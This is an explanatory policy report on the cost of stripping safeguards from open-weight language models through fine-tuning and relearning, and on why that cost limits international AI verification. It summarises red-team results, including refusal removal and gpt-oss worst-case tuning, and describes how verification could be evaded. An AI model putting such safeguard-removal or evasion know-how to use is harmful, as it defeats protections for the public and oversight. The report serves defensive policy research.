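# The cost of removing AI safeguards and what it means for governments in international AI verification

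## What are AI safeguards, and what would it mean for one country to verify another's AI?

An AI safeguard is anything that keeps an AI model from giving dangerous help, for example with making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Developers build safeguards into most of the language models they offer to the public. Someone with a copy of a model can try to disable them while keeping the model's abilities, which is called safeguard removal. Researchers have spent several years measuring the data, computing time, money, skill and working time this takes, which together make up the removal cost. The figures matter to a developer deciding whether to publish a model. They may also matter for international agreements on AI, under which one government would need to check the models that another runs.

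### What a model is made of

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. These start as random numbers, and training sets their values. During training, the model receives a passage of text and predicts the next word, and the training software then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. After trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, the model can write, program and answer questions about chemistry.

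Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small amount of data. Developers use it to turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant with a particular manner and limits. It works much like the original training but costs far less, so someone who could never have trained a model from scratch may well be able to fine-tune one.

Weights are also just a file. A trillion weights at one byte each fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model of that size still takes a rack of expensive hardware, but copying it takes only hours.

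### Where safeguards sit

Developers safeguard AI models in three ways: they train the model to refuse some requests, place filters around it, and leave some knowledge out of it.

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on many examples of such requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, along with the abilities it restrains, so a model that refuses to explain a nerve agent may still contain all the information needed to explain it. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can weaken its refusals. Customers who use the model only over the internet can't change the weights directly. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which training data to accept.

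A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads incoming requests and outgoing answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It runs on the server alongside the main model. Only the server's operator can tighten it, loosen it or switch it off, and they can do so in minutes without training any model. Someone who downloads the main model's weights and runs them at home has no filter unless they install one.

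Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain documents, such as detailed virology, from the training data before training starts. Someone who wants the missing ability then has to find the material and teach it to the model, rather than just untrain a habit. The protection lasts only until someone does this, and the filtering may make the model worse at legitimate work in nearby fields.

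Researchers use "tamper resistance" to mean how well a model's safeguards survive attempts to train or edit them away. The term applies to refusals and to safeguards that rely on the model lacking certain knowledge, but it hardly fits filters, which don't protect against the people who operate them.

### Closed and open-weight models

How much this matters depends on who has the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send requests. If a safeguard fails, the developer can add a filter overnight, retrain the model, suspend an account or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The developer can publish a safer version later, but no one can recall the copies already downloaded, and they will keep working. A licence may forbid misuse, but it does little to stop an anonymous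 user in another country.

A closed model is closed to its customers, but its developer holds the weights and can alter them at will. Many developers also keep a helpful-only model in-house, which either never learned to refuse requests or had its refusals trained out. A government may also obtain the weights through its authority over the developer or through espionage. Safeguards on a closed model therefore restrain the public much more firmly than they restrain the developer or the state behind it.

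### Declaring and checking

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other side is complying with an agreement. A verification regime is the full set of declarations, inspections and technical checks used to do this. The usual precedent is nuclear arms control. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, for example, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could be used to verify compliance with a limit on the size of tests.

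Writers on AI verification often borrow two terms from cryptography. The Prover is the party showing that it complies, and the Verifier is the party checking. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be both Prover and Verifier.

The Prover begins with a declaration, and the declaration has to be narrow. "Our AI is safe" gives a Verifier nothing to check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat the translation of broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as a task in its own right. Three sample claims appear in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a short explainer from an engineering firm that builds equipment for the purpose:

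- certain chips only run finished models and do no training;
- the model running on certain chips is a specific one that has passed certain tests;
- a training run is following code and data that the parties agreed on.

The claim about a tested model bears most directly on safeguards. The claim that no training is taking place would cover them too, because fine-tuning is training. But every regime has a detection floor, the smallest amount of computing it can distinguish from error in its own accounts, and a fine-tuning job may be small enough to fall below it.

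The Verifier also has to work with limited access. No government or company will hand its best model to a rival, and Amodo expects the parties to withhold weights, training data and customer data while opening a few agreed claims to outside checks. Amodo considers this feasible, but it is building a pilot system and so has a stake in the answer. Shih and colleagues are more cautious. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and call for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements.

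Even if the Verifier tests a model correctly and the safeguards hold, the result applies only to the weights and filters it tested. After the inspectors leave, the Prover can fine-tune the model, switch off a filter or load a different model onto the same machines. It can also leave the tested copy untouched in the declared data centre and run an altered copy elsewhere. The test result would still be accurate, but it would not show whether the safeguards hold on the system the Prover is now running.

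### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has yet had to solve this problem, because the agreements so far contain no verification. The American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in late September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a more modest result, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes the same two measures, but none of the eight items lets either country inspect or test anything in the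 other.

An incident channel differs from verification because the government with the problem decides whether to call and what to say, and the other government has to take its account on trust. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what kinds of notification each side would give.

The US-China dialogue may come closer to verification. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful groundwork, since the two countries must agree on tests before either can claim that a model passed them. But exchanging methods would not give either side the right to test the other's models. President Trump had also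 said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20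 summit in Miami.

Wider efforts are no further along. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That oversight could grow into verification, but so far Guterres has only asked for it.

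Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo presents verification technology as the way to do this. If governments adopt this technology, they will have to decide how long a passed test should remain valid.

### Removal cost as a validity period

One proposal is to base how long a verification result stays valid on how long it takes to remove the model's safeguards. If experiments show that a skilled team needs two months to disable them, a Verifier could treat a passing result as valid for slightly less than two months and schedule the next inspection within that time. Better tamper resistance would allow longer intervals between inspections. If the safeguards could be removed in an afternoon, a passing result would be reliable for only a few hours.

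The idea is attractive because it replaces a vague worry with a number that researchers can estimate on open-weight models without seeing anyone's secrets. A verification regime with few inspectors could also use that number to decide where to send them first.

It depends on an analogy with things that wear out, however. A yearly inspection makes sense for a car because brake pads wear at a roughly known rate, more or less whoever owns the car. Weights do not wear. They change when someone decides to change them, and how long that takes depends on who is doing it. Researchers usually report the computing part of removal cost in chip-hours, meaning one chip working for one hour, or in the money needed to rent them. Neither is a length of time until somebody specifies how many chips are available. If the work divides evenly, then

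time needed = chip-hours ÷ number of chips.

The published costs of removing safeguards come from researchers with modest means, and many are tiny compared with the cost of training the model. A government may have national compute, meaning the AI chips and data centres that it owns, directs or can commandeer. More chips can finish the same work sooner. A hypothetical job of 1,000 chip-hours would take one chip about six weeks and a thousand chips an hour.

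The proposal also assumes that the Prover would get an unrestricted model by removing safeguards, and it assumes a particular purpose for the agreement. Washington and Beijing might want to stop each other from running such models. Or they might mainly want to stop diffusion, the spread of a capability to actors who could not have built it, above all non-state actors such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups. Bessent's remarks in November were consistent with both aims, since he spoke of risks that the two countries share and of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

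Before anyone writes removal cost into an inspection schedule, they need to know which actors a verification regime must guard against and which actors removal cost would stop.

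## How much does it cost to remove a model's safeguards?

The cost depends mostly on the kind of safeguard. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove an outside filter for free. Undoing trained refusals takes a little further training. Adding knowledge that the developer left out of training takes much more, though the best-documented attacks of this kind have used less than $200 of computing.

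In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make the work "sufficiently onerous". Even when a model withstands thousands of training steps, they write, an attack "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". (A training step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.) Casper and O'Brien build such defences themselves, so they have no obvious reason to understate how well they work.

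### Refusals

Researchers have known for some time that refusals are fragile. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts a 2024 result in which researchers compromised the safety training of a commercial OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, using the company's own fine-tuning service.

Since then many groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove, or to make a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous subject, with little success. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update on technical safeguards, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse the techniques then available. Developers of a defence often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues describe much weaker results when outside teams attack it. The best defences fail after several hundred steps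 at most, and many fail after a few dozen. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Fine-tuning is also only one way to alter a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists a range of changes someone with the weights could make, and concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across that range. An estimate of the removal cost based on fine-tuning alone may therefore be too high, because another method may be cheaper.

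### Knowledge the model never had

A few training examples are enough to undo refusals because the knowledge is still in the model. Unlearning has mostly turned out to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and a little more training brings it back.

Developers can leave the relevant documents out of the training data, which researchers call data filtering. The model then has no hidden knowledge to recover, and teaching it the subject from scratch takes far more text than recovering hidden knowledge would. Data filtering is separate from the filters placed around a running model.

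In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder a model is to attack when dangerous material is filtered out of its training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, software searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strict version of the filter removed any document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A gentler version, applied to the last phase of training, passed the suspect documents to a small AI classifier that could reinstate harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

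To test what the models knew without handling anything dangerous, the team used a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing among the four choices would score 25%. So the team kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and their scores on other subjects didn't fall.

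The filtered models then went through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. They withstood more than ten times as much of this as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly eroded the added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A business that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore remove such safeguards by accident.

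Data filtering, however, does not stop a model from reading a paper on a subject it never learned and answering questions from it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did this well. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen topic, stopped the models from using such papers, but no defence in the study survived an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. The researchers note that someone who already has the right documents gains less from the model. They also tried teaching the models false biology as further protection, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

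### What relearning costs

Ten thousand steps take little computing when the model is small. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost by assuming that the 17 hours covered all four of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks. One full attack would then take about 10 chip-hours and cost $50 at a rental price of $5 per chip-hour. The paper concludes that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. If each attack took 17 hours, the cost would be $170 per attack.

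The $50 is also approximate because O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to the end of the 10,000 steps, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat those steps as what it takes to recover the lost ability. A full recovery might need somewhat more. Casper and colleagues mention "minutes", but a job of 10 chip-hours takes ten minutes only if the work divides evenly among 60 chips. On one rented chip it takes 10 hours.

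The attack takes far less computing than the defence. O'Brien and colleagues used 80 H100 chips for a day and a half to filter their data. That is 2,880 chip-hours, nearly 300 times the chip time of one attack. The H100 is slightly older than the H200, but the difference doesn't change this conclusion.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own attacks on a different kind of model, the protein language model, which learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do, but the models might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The team trained models of five sizes on the same amount of data, which makes the sizes easy to compare. They left viral proteins out of the data, then measured how much computing it took to restore the lost ability. They priced an hour on an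 H100 chip at $4 and give a dollar figure only for the largest model. The dollar figures here for the smaller models use the same rate.

| Weights in the model | Computing to restore the lost ability (billion billion operations) | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
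| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

Cost rises with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. The attack also made the 650-million-weight model slightly worse at predictions for non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones. Maiwald and colleagues call data filtering moderately effective at suppressing the ability to make predictions for viral proteins, but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data.

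Researchers have since looked for stronger versions of the method. Earlier work had removed whole documents from the training data, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead reduced performance only to that of an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance.

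The factor of 7,000 measures how limited the model's knowledge is when its developer releases it, not how quickly an attacker can teach it the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. Against such attacks, Rathi and Radford found that their models were about ten times as robust as models treated with a leading unlearning method. O'Brien and colleagues had found a similar result for document filtering.

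Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got further by filtering the data and also pushing the unwanted subject out of the model during training. They also used medicine as the stand-in. At 1 billion weights, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an ordinary model as a model with filtered data alone did. This is the largest gain in tamper resistance among these studies, but the added cost to an attacker is still modest. If the gain carried over in full to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, a $50 attack would cost $1,000.

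It isn't settled why filtered models relearn slowly. The explanation above is that the information is missing, but an experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) complicates this. The researchers rewrote the weights of the unfiltered model in a mathematically equivalent form, so that it gave the same answers. It then relearned the subject more slowly than the strictly filtered model, although it had been trained on all the data. The researchers tested one set of attacks at one budget, and they note that an attack on all of the weights could behave differently. Still, the result suggests that the measured cost of an attack depends on the attacker's method as well as on what information the model lacks. A published removal cost is therefore specific to one team's method, and a better method might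 cost less.

### Two releases from Moonshot

The models in these experiments are small, and researchers built them to be attacked. Evidence on the largest open-weight models is more limited, and some of it concerns how much safeguarding they had to begin with.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test advanced models, jointly assessed its hacking skills and found it well behind the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours,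 K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. To see what the American developers' models could do, they had to use a special configuration with the outside safeguards switched off, but they tested K3 without modification. For this kind of misuse, the cost of removing K3's safeguards was therefore effectively zero. The test covered only hacking, so K3 may well refuse requests about other dangers, such as biological weapons, and the cost of undoing those refusals would have to be estimated from other sources.

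Moonshot took a different approach with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026. The company describes it on the Kimi website as K3 with much more training. During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the exercises on which it rewarded the model. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

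Moonshot also trained a comparison version without the cuts to its hacking skills, which developers rarely do. Its in-house test gives the model the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint, and three attempts to take control of the program. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

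Data removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solves four in five tasks and is far better at them than its predecessor. Maier calls the effect more modest than the announcement suggests. Moonshot's stated aim was also modest, and it didn't promise a model that can't hack. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that would push the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability.

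The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* has at least two likely causes. First, O'Brien and colleagues removed the biology from the data before training their models, whereas Moonshot started from K3, which had already finished its main training, and removed material from the later stages. Second, hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Before K3.1 Pro appeared, Casper and colleagues had noted that data filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but had listed as an open problem whether it would work where harmful and useful skills overlap so closely.

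Moonshot reported the effect of the cuts but not what it would cost to reverse them. On this test, an attacker who fully restored the missing data would gain at most 9.5 points. The attacker could get half of that gain without any training by downloading DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, which scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count.

### What the figures include and omit

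Published removal costs are mostly the price of renting chips for a successful training run, which is often not the largest part of the total cost.

These cost figures leave out skilled labor. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may be unable to fine-tune a language model at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that many ordinary users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. If a specialist paid a hypothetical $100 an hour needed two working weeks to prepare and check a $50 attack, the wages would be $8,000.

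The $50 price also assumes that suitable training text is ready to use. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection that other researchers had already assembled and share with people who register for it. It covers biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. Someone who wanted text on dangerous biology would have to find it, check that it was correct, and turn it into training data, and some of it may not exist in writing. Casper and colleagues leave open how much this would slow an attacker. Finding data is hardly an obstacle to removing a model's refusals, which takes only a few dozen examples.

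The cost figures rarely include failed attempts either. The $50 covers one of the four attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and they also tried a variation that brought no improvement. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack's success depends on many settings, that nobody yet knows which ones matter, and that trying every combination would be too expensive. A first-time attacker would probably pay for several runs before getting one that worked.

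It is also unclear what counts as successfully removing a safeguard. Studies that try to restore missing knowledge stop when a model matches an unfiltered one on a test, usually multiple-choice questions or a measure of how well it predicts text. The *Deep Ignorance* models were never strong, because the team trained them only until the unfiltered one got half of the biology questions right. Restoring that score falls far short of getting reliable help with a weapon. Developers would provide better evidence if they attacked their own models before publishing them and reported the results. When Casper and colleagues looked, they knew of only one leading open-weight model whose developer had done this, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

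One omission works in the opposite direction, because the figures cover only what the first person pays to remove a model's safeguards. Anyone can post an altered model online for others to download, and those later users pay only for the download and the machine to run it on. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

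That machine can be the largest cost for a very large model. A model with 6.9 billion weights fits on one chip, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes ten chips, which rent for about $50 an hour in total at the price above. Training needs more memory than that.

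Nobody has published the cost of restoring missing knowledge in a model the size of K3. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, as it roughly did between the two largest protein models, the $47 to $79 for 3 billion weights would become about $45,000 to $75,000 for K3. This extrapolation is crude because it spans a nearly thousandfold increase in size and goes from protein models to a language model. K3 also uses only some of its weights for each word, which would lower the cost. Removing K3's refusals should cost far less because it takes hundreds of training steps at most, but the attacker would still need a machine big enough to hold the model.

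## Why does a cost that stops a hobbyist not stop a government?

The most expensive removal job in the estimates so far, restoring missing knowledge to a model the size of Kimi K3, might cost $75,000 in computing. That is more than most hobbyists would spend on a project but a negligible expense for most governments. Whether a price deters someone depends on what they expect to get for it and what else they could lose.

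### Weighing the cost against the prize

A short formula makes the comparison explicit. An actor that weighs gains against losses will remove a model's safeguards if

V − c − pS > 0

V is the value of the altered model to that actor, compared with doing without it, and c is the cost of removing the safeguards. The chance of detection is p, and S is the penalty that follows. If V, c and S are in dollars, pS is the average loss from punishment, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million penalty counts as $100,000.

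Suppose removing a model's safeguards costs $500. That is realistic for refusals. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that researchers in April 2026 needed less than $500 of computing for a fine-tuning experiment on Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model. A hobbyist who would get $200 worth of use out of the altered model, and who runs no real risk of punishment, would lose $300 by going ahead. If the price fell to $100, the same hobbyist would gain $100, so cost determines whether removal is worthwhile for someone who places a low value on the altered model.

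Suppose a government values the altered model at $1 billion. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, assigns that budget to the most capable class of attacker, and a state willing to spend that much on an operation presumably values the result at least as highly. Suppose also that researchers make removing the safeguards 10,000 times more expensive, far beyond the ten- or twentyfold gains that the best methods so far have made over earlier ones. The price would rise from $500 to $5 million, or 0.5% of the model's value to the government.

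At that scale c drops out and pS decides. The government holds back only if

p > (V − c) ÷ S

If the penalty is worth $10 billion, the chance of detection must exceed 10% to deter a government when removal costs $500, and 9.95% when it costs $5 million. Making removal 10,000 times more expensive therefore lowers the required chance of detection by only 0.05 percentage points.

These values are hypothetical, and nobody knows what an unrestricted model is worth to a state. That worth, V, is large only if the safeguards block something the state badly wants and can't get elsewhere. Writers on verification still plan for high stakes. The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on evading verification.

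Removal cost still matters to anyone for whom the value of the altered model, V, is close to the cost of removal, c. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study of how dangerous AI capabilities spread, Sytsma (2026) weighs value against cost in a similar way and concludes that raising the cost of a capability changes the decision only for actors near the margin. If removal goes from $500 to $5,000 and there is no risk of punishment, the increase deters only those who value the altered model at between $500 and $5,000. Sytsma also notes that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall as hardware and methods improve, so controls that rely on raising costs can weaken even when policy stays the same.

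*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds the same split into a formal model of whether developers should release weights. The paper assumes that "sophisticated adversaries", such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, gain as much from an AI model released with safeguards as from one released without them, and that safeguards only reduce misuse by opportunistic users. Because these are assumptions, they show how a specialist expects states to behave but aren't evidence that states behave that way.

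States rarely penalise each other with fines. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with limited resources facing a party that has an incentive to cheat. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, because in arms control a known violator faces much tighter surveillance. If the inspector can commit in advance to the right randomised schedule, the other party complies for as long as inspections remain. The deterrent here is the threat of inspection, which corresponds to pS.

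### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND created its scale to help AI companies decide how much security they need against the theft of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by funding, staff, skill and existing infrastructure. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, uses the same scale with the same budgets and staffing.

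The last two columns of the table show where two estimated removal costs fall on the scale. They are $50 for a small model with filtered data and $75,000 for Kimi K3.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | $50 job | $75,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person, several days | up to $1,000 | 5% of budget | 75 times the budget |
| OC2 | one person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | 0.5% | 7.5 times the budget |
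| OC3 | ten people, several months | up to $1 million | 0.005% | 7.5% |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million | 0.0005% | 0.75% |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | up to $1 billion | 0.000005% | 0.0075% |

OC1 covers many hobbyist hackers, and OC2 covers many individual professionals. OC3 includes well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders at the target company. OC4 covers the ordinary work of leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

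The cost of removing safeguards is a barrier mainly at the bottom of this scale. OC1 and OC2 cannot afford the $75,000 job. Even the $50 job is hard for them if they have to hire a specialist, because the $8,000 in wages is eight times an OC1 budget and most of an OC2 budget. Neither job costs more than a tenth of the budget at OC3 or above.

RAND's categories don't fit safeguard removal perfectly. They describe operations to steal something, and mainly cover the skills of hackers and spies, not of people who train models. The budgets are also upper limits. A state wouldn't spend $1 billion on removing safeguards, and RAND notes that even the most advanced states seldom mount OC5 operations. But a $75,000 job doesn't need the priority of an OC5 operation. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and removing safeguards would take less than 1% of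 the budget for one such operation.

Poorer states can also afford it. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and $75,000 is less than 0.02% of the lower figure. RAND also warns against judging what an attack costs a state by its full price. States reuse tools and infrastructure, so the next operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. Similarly, a government that already has data centres and a team able to train models doesn't need to rent chips or hire specialists to remove a model's safeguards.

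### The cost of starting from scratch

There is also a limit to how expensive safeguard removal can become for an actor that can train models itself. If removing the safeguards from someone else's model costs more than training a comparable one without them, the actor can train its own. The cost that matters is the cheaper of the two:

effective cost = the smaller of c and T

where T is the cost of training a comparable model. However good tamper resistance gets, this actor never needs to pay more than T.

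Researchers who build tamper-resistant models have treated this limit as their goal. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed "task blocking", which means training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task takes more data or computing. The researchers wanted adaptation to take so much of either that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". They tested the idea by making a small language model hard to adapt to identifying people's gender while keeping it useful for classifying their professions. If a defence like this worked perfectly on a leading model, it would stop a hobbyist completely, because a hobbyist can't train such a model at all.

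A perfect defence against safeguard removal is worth much less if the state can train its own model. RAND's 2024 study cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These are old models, and a leading one today may well cost more. If T, the cost of training a comparable model, is $200 million, a perfect defence reduces the $1 billion prize by a fifth, and the detection rate needed to deter the government falls from 10% to 8%. If the state already has a comparable model, it has already paid T, so the defence on the other model adds no cost.

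The limit is much higher for countries without a leading AI industry. Reed, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier model, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. That is one commentator's figure for an entire programme, and a single training run would cost far less. Still, a model that resisted all tampering would be an obstacle for these countries, at least until another developer published an equally capable model without such protection. Nobody has built such a defence, so for now these countries face the same small removal costs as everyone else.

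Research on defences reflects the same limit. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines two standards for a defence. Under strong resistance, no amount of harmful fine-tuning pushes the model past a set level of harmfulness. Under weak resistance, passing that level takes at least a certain number of training steps, which the defender tries to set above the attacker's budget. The paper assumes that the attacker can't afford to train a language model from scratch, and leaves richer attackers to "compute governance", meaning control over who gets large numbers of AI chips.

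One of the newest defences, the method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and works less well under the most aggressive attacks. A defence that only slows attackers works best against those with the least computing power.

A verification regime would have to raise costs much further to stop a government from removing safeguards than to stop it from doing a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends making violations costlier by multiple orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. At 100 times, a three-month training run would take 25 years. A safeguard removal job of 10 chip-hours would take 1,000 chip-hours, or about an hour on a thousand chips, which is well within a government's reach.

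### What OpenAI assumed about its adversary

The most thorough published attempt to take a well-funded attacker's point of view comes from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss, the company's two open-weight models. They tested a near-final version of the larger model before release.

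The team assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, which corresponds to OC4 on RAND's scale. The team also used OpenAI's most effective internal training techniques, which few outside attackers could match. But it assumed that the adversary had neither the expertise nor the computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

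A further round of training easily removed the model's refusals. It then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and, with mild adjustments, kept its performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The seven-figure sum is the adversary's total budget, not the price of this step. The result is easy to believe because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own safeguards, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in showing that its model was safe to publish.

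The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In biology its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. The team compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

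Extra training on 264 practice challenges made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level challenges improved only within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model the team tested failed every task unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so there was no safeguard to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising approaches too early.

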